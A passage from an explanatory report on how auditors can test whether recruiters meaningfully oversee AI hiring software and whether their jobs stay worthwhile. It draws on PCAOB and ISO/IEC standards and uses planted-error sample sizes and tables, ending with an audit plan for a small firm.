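*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, distinguishes between a control's design and its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with enough authority follow it. It operates effectively if such people do follow it. An auditor can also examine the design alone. *AT Section 501*, an archived PCAOB standard, describes engagements of this kind, which involve no claim about how the control operates. Anyone who receives an audit report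 on AI oversight should check whether it covers operation or only design.

The auditor also has to measure whether the control achieves its aim, because human review of AI is less dependable than a well-designed accounting control, which will usually work if people follow it. If two managers must match every invoice to a delivery note before the company pays, few false invoices will get through. The European recruiters and bankers had the authority to reject the AI's advice and often did, but they were no more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

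| | Human oversight | Meaningful work |
|---|---|---|
| The practice exists on paper | Written rules, software settings, and enough paid hours for the reading they require | Job descriptions and schedules that give every recruiter whole posts to fill |
| People carry it out | Logs, direct observation, and a sample of rejected applications | Calendars, and documents that show who wrote the advert and held the interviews |
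| It achieves its aim | Planted errors, and a second reading of real decisions | Questionnaire answers against a comparison group, turnover, and confidential interviews |

The PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them, inspecting records and repeating the check oneself. Asking staff is never enough alone, because a recruiter may sincerely believe that they read every application when the log shows a run of decisions four seconds apart. A control can have occasional lapses without having failed. But an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than that it is, so one afternoon of four-second decisions raises serious doubt even though one careful afternoon would do little to show that the control works.

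For meaningful work, the ranking of evidence partly reverses, because records can show that a recruiter has varied tasks, but only the recruiter knows whether the job feels worth doing. The auditor still needs the records, because a contented recruiter may have adapted to a poor job.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar choice for the AI Act, between checklists and empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that overseers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time and the auditor counts the errors they notice and correctly override. A checklist takes few resources, but oversight can pass it without catching any errors. A test needs people who know how to run studies and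 may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test when a checklist's result isn't clear enough. That seems too lenient for software that affects who gets a job, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result.

### A template for describing oversight

Before testing anything, an auditor needs an accurate description of who oversees what. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for this, with three parts:

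- the task: its goals and risks, how the AI system works and fails, who uses it, and under what rules
- the oversight: its purpose, its tools, the overseers' skills, authority, duties and intentions, and the reporting lines
- the process: which signals overseers monitor, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do

A company fills in the last two parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. It can leave out any of these layers that aren't relevant to its role.

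Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, software transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors that can lower scores, and the errors are worse for applicants whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager receives warnings about transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician compares scores between groups, and a compliance officer judges whether any differences are unfair. An auditor who read this would know to test the system with bad microphones and foreign accents.

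The completed form in the hiring example also lacks something an auditor needs, which is the transcript error rate at which the manager must ignore the score. It leaves that decision to the overseers. If a manager accepts a score based on a transcript with one wrong word in five, the auditor can't tell whether anyone broke a rule. Air traffic control is easier to audit because the systems log every action controllers take, including what they say to pilots.

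With automated insulin delivery, the overseer is usually the patient, who can compare the device's readings with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating. Recruiters who oversee hiring software also need evidence that doesn't come from the software, so the auditor should check that they read the application itself and not just the software's summary.

According to Gaube and colleagues, filling in the template revealed risks that people might otherwise have overlooked, such as unclear responsibilities in hiring. Answering in detail required input from people who do the task, technical experts and specialists in AI governance. The case studies tested whether the template was practical but not whether overseers then caught more errors. The template also has no entry for the quality of the overseer's job, so a company would have to add one.

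### What a certificate covers

A company may offer a certificate instead of test results. The best-known one for AI governance shows compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must also assess its risks, act on them, evaluate whether the actions worked, and carry out internal audits and management reviews.

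The organisation itself decides which activities the management system covers and which risks are acceptable. It lists the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability" and justifies leaving others out. According to a note in the standard, controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets rules for certifiers. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of training and recent experience auditing management systems. A certifier can't advise its clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits, even under another name. If a client withholds confidential records that the audit depends on, the audit can't take place until the client and certifier agree on access.

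These rules offer some protection against incompetent auditors and auditors who check their own advice. But they require auditors to know about AI, law, risk and the client's business, not psychology or job design. Langer and colleagues think that testing overseers properly takes people with a background in fields such as psychology.

A third standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, organisations should make these assessments during design, at deployment and after significant changes. They should also set thresholds for sensitive uses and decide who signs off. The standard's contents list (ISO, 2025) includes unintended uses, foreseeable misuse and the people directly affected. CMS's examples of possible harms and benefits include fairness, privacy and environmental effects but not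 job quality, though the employer could include its recruiters among the people affected. An assessment made before the software arrives is a forecast, so an auditor should compare it with what happened afterwards.

The employer could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its recruiters missed half of the software's errors. A certifier could confirm that the employer had a good policy, trained staff, complete logs and an annual review. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a software firm with a certified management system can't use the certificate to label its ranking software as certified.

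The employer can make its certificate more informative by setting an objective that recruiters catch 90% of planted errors. ISO/IEC 42001 defines effectiveness partly as achieving planned results, so the certifier would have a reason to ask for the test results. A customer should ask for them too, along with the scope of the certificate and the statement of applicability.

Evidence is even harder to define for AI agents. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared standards and rules relevant to drug development, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. They found no minimum requirements for reconstructing the steps an agent had taken. In one of their examples, an agent that recommends hospitals for a clinical trial reads the trial's requirements correctly and finds the right data on past recruitment, but fails to pass on each hospital's current capacity. The final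 ranking looks plausible but is misleading. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore rate the agent's risk before counting human review as a safeguard, and then test the review like any other control.

### Auditing the recruiters' oversight

The auditor should start with rejected applicants. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that in the same hiring process a manager may assess one candidate carefully and reject another with a click because of a low score. A sample of successful candidates would show only the careful decisions. After speaking to 30 employers, the ICO found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to an article published by the legal directory Chambers.

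Review times can expose bad oversight but can't prove that oversight is good. If 1,000 applications need six minutes each, or 100 hours in total, and the schedule allows only 60 hours, the auditor can conclude from the schedule alone that recruiters are skimming or skipping some. An average of about six minutes can also mislead, because half the applications may have stayed open for almost 12 minutes while the recruiter did something else, and the other half for only ten seconds. The auditor should find the shortest reviews and read those applications.

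Override rates are even less informative alone. Each row of the table describes 1,000 applications that the software recommended rejecting.

| Recruiters | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Wrong rejections left | Needless interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 50 (5%) | 5 | 15 |
| Overriding at random | 40 | 50 (5%) | 38 | 48 |
| Careful, with better software | 10 | 10 (1%) | 1 | 1 |
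| Catching only obvious errors | 40 | 10 (1%) | 32 | 2 |

The override rate alone doesn't show an auditor whether recruiters are reviewing the software's output carefully. A rate of 5% could reflect good judgement or chance, and a rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that the recruiters are inattentive. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with a close reading of individual cases.

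A very low override rate is still a reason to look more closely. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO wanted companies to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest auditing a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the system, which most companies have less reason to examine than the overrides.

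The auditor should also find out what happened after each override. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken human control while appearing to preserve it, and recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes. The auditor could trace 30 reinstated applicants to see whether they got an interview. If a hiring manager had rejected 25 of them again after a glance at the software's score, the recruiters would have very little power, however good their judgement was.

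Auditors need to interpret the number of appeals with the same care. A small number may mean that there are few errors, but it may also mean that rejected applicants don't know they can appeal or fear that appealing will count against them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests checking whether people can use the procedure, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether a different person re-examines the case.

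Recording when each error came to light is also useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether they found a defect during review, between review and production, or after production. The employer could similarly record whether it discovered a wrong rejection at the first reading, at a second reading or after an appeal. If a growing share of errors comes to light at the later stages, the first readers may be getting worse, or the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

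None of these records shows how many errors everyone missed. Planted errors can help, because the auditor already knows the right answer. *Human review*, part of the ICO's guidance on auditing, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the company gives reviewers misleading information to see whether they disagree with it.

### How many errors to plant

If recruiters miss a share *m* of errors, their chance of catching all of *n* independent planted errors is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A team that misses 5% of errors has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of catching all 59 planted errors, and a team that misses more has a lower chance. So if the recruiters catch all 59, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below about 5%.

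The table shows how many errors the auditor needs to plant for other results.

| To show a miss rate below | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A test that allows no misses would fail many good teams. Recruiters who miss only 2% of errors would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time. A longer test that allows one or two misses is fairer, but the auditor has to set the length and the pass mark in advance, because adding more errors until the team passes would make the 95% meaningless.

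The employer's test requires recruiters to catch 36 of 40 planted errors each quarter. If they catch exactly 36, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 21%. Four such quarters combined (144 of 160 errors caught) would lower that limit to about 15%. The employer therefore shouldn't advertise a pass as proof that its recruiters miss fewer than one error in ten.

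Reading 59 planted applications takes about six hours. The recruiters review around 13,000 recommended rejections a quarter, so the test would add less than half a percent to their reading. The test is suitable for judging the team, but it is too small to rank the four recruiters. Each would see only about 15 planted errors, and someone who catches all 15 might still miss as many as 18% in the long run.

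The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. Fifty-nine versions of the same applicant are almost a single test. The auditor should plant different kinds of error, involving for example a career break, a foreign qualification or an unusual career, and spread them across recruiters, days and times. Wrong rejections found through second readings and appeals are good models if the auditor changes the personal details. The result still applies only to the kinds of error the auditor planted.

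The auditor should add a blind second reading of real decisions and plant some applicants whom the software is right to rank low, to expose recruiters who override the software every time.

An auditor needs to repeat the test because people's behaviour changes. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

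### Auditing the recruiters' work

A firm with four recruiters is too small to provide its own comparison group for changes in job quality. Suppose a larger employer has 200 recruiters in 20 offices and gives the software to ten randomly chosen offices. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, autonomy falls from 62 to 55 in those offices and from 61 to 59 in the others. The estimated effect of the software is a fall of five points, not seven, because autonomy also fell by two points in the offices without the software. The auditor should make the same comparison for variety and feedback.

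Turnover is harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but it changes slowly and depends partly on luck. If 18 of 100 recruiters leave the offices with the software and 12 of 100 leave the others, the difference could easily be due to chance. Turnover can also distort the questionnaire results, because the average score may rise when the unhappiest recruiters leave, even if nobody's job has improved. The auditor should therefore look at the leavers' earlier answers and try to interview them.

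Relabelling tasks can easily inflate the time recorded as skilled work, so the recruiters should agree with management in advance on which tasks count as skilled. The auditor can then pick random half-hours from recent weeks, ask each recruiter what they were doing, and compare the answers with calendars and documents. Forty half-hours per recruiter would give the share of skilled time to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a third from almost nothing but not from a quarter.

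Confidential interviews can explain why a measure such as autonomy has fallen. The cause may be the software, or a new manager who arrived in the same month. The auditor should ask which part of the job people miss and what happened the last time they disagreed with the software. The second question also helps the auditor assess oversight, since the answers can show whether recruiters get into trouble for overriding the software.

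### When the evidence can mislead

In a small team, an average can reveal a person's answer. Suppose four recruiters rate their job from 1 to 5, the average is 4, and the manager knows that three of them gave it a 5. The fourth must have given it a 1. The firm could join other small firms and have an outside organisation publish only their combined results. It could also let an outside interviewer write a summary that the recruiters approve before management sees it. The recruiters could then remove anything that identifies them, though they may also remove a criticism that management needs to hear.

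Staff who know about a test may be more careful than usual. The firm shouldn't hide that it runs tests, but it can keep the timing secret and spread the planted applications over the whole quarter. The auditor can compare the time recruiters spend on planted applications with the time they spend on real ones that they override. If the planted ones take much longer, recruiters may be recognising them. A poor result is informative even if staff suspect a test. Anthropic's testers knew somebody was evaluating them, and most still approved the dangerous command.

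Monitoring meant to protect recruiters' work can make it worse. A recruiter whose employer records every click may feel less trusted and avoid difficult cases that take longer. A few hours of testing with planted errors each quarter can replace a lot of continuous surveillance. The firm should keep the logs that the law or the audit requires, give access to the auditor rather than the recruiters' manager, and rule out using the logs in decisions about pay or discipline. It should also ask recruiters whether monitoring has made their work worse, and stop collecting data that nobody has used.

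An auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. ISO/IEC 42006 stops certifiers from selling advice to the same client, but the client can still choose and pay them. The best available remedy is to have the auditor chosen by people who want to find the faults, such as employees' representatives or a customer. The fee should be fixed in advance, and the recruiters should receive the report at the same time as management. The auditor should also keep the planted applications and the raw results so that others can check the scoring. These measures don't make the auditor fully independent, but they make a dishonest result riskier.

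The hardest problem is that there is no agreed limit on how many errors an overseer may miss. Research doesn't provide a figure. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The draft European standard may not set a pass mark either. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had chosen as the best possible.

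The employer can still work out a minimum. If 4% of the software's recommendations are wrong and recruiters mistakenly override 3% of the correct ones, they have to catch at least 72% of the errors, or their review adds more errors than it removes. If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a needless interview, the minimum falls to 36%. Any higher threshold depends on how much the employer is willing to spend to protect applicants. The employer should set the threshold before the test, explain its reasons, and publish both the threshold and the result so that applicants and regulators can object.

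### An audit plan for the employer

The table applies these methods to the firm with four recruiters. The figures are starting points, and the firm should agree on them with its recruiters before the first test. For planted errors, the firm waits for two bad quarters in a row before changing anything, because even good recruiters often fail a single quarter. Recruiters who catch 90% of errors would fail two in a row only about 14% of the time, while those who catch 80% would do so about 85% of the time.

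| Practice | Owner | Evidence | Frequency | Finding that should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters read every application before rejecting it | Head of recruitment | Schedules, review times, and the 50 shortest reviews | Monthly | Too few hours for the reading, or more than 5% of reviews under one minute |
| Recruiters can override the software | Head of recruitment | What happened to 30 reinstated applicants | Quarterly | A rejection letter went out anyway, or a manager reversed an override without giving a reason |
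| Recruiters catch wrong rejections | Managing director; an outside tester writes the cases | 40 planted errors | Quarterly | Fewer than 36 caught in two quarters running |
| Recruiters leave correct rejections alone | Head of recruitment | A second reading of 100 real decisions, without the first answer | Quarterly | Needless interviews do more harm than the wrong rejections that recruiters prevent |
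| Rejected applicants can appeal | Legal adviser | Trial appeals, waiting times and results | Twice a year | A trial applicant can't find the procedure, or the same recruiter decides the appeal |
| Recruiters fill posts from start to finish | Head of recruitment | Schedules, checked against random half-hours | Quarterly | Anyone spends less than a third of their time on this for two quarters running |
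| The job stays worthwhile | Managing director | Outside interviews, turnover, and a questionnaire pooled with other firms | Before new software, six months after, then yearly | Two recruiters miss the same part of the job, or scores fall five points more than in the comparison firms |
| Monitoring stays limited | Data protection adviser | A record of who opened the logs and why | Quarterly | Anyone uses the logs for pay or discipline |
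| Audits stay independent | Managing director, with the recruiters' representative | The auditor's contract, scope and other work for the firm | Yearly | The auditor also advises the firm, or the scope leaves out recruitment |
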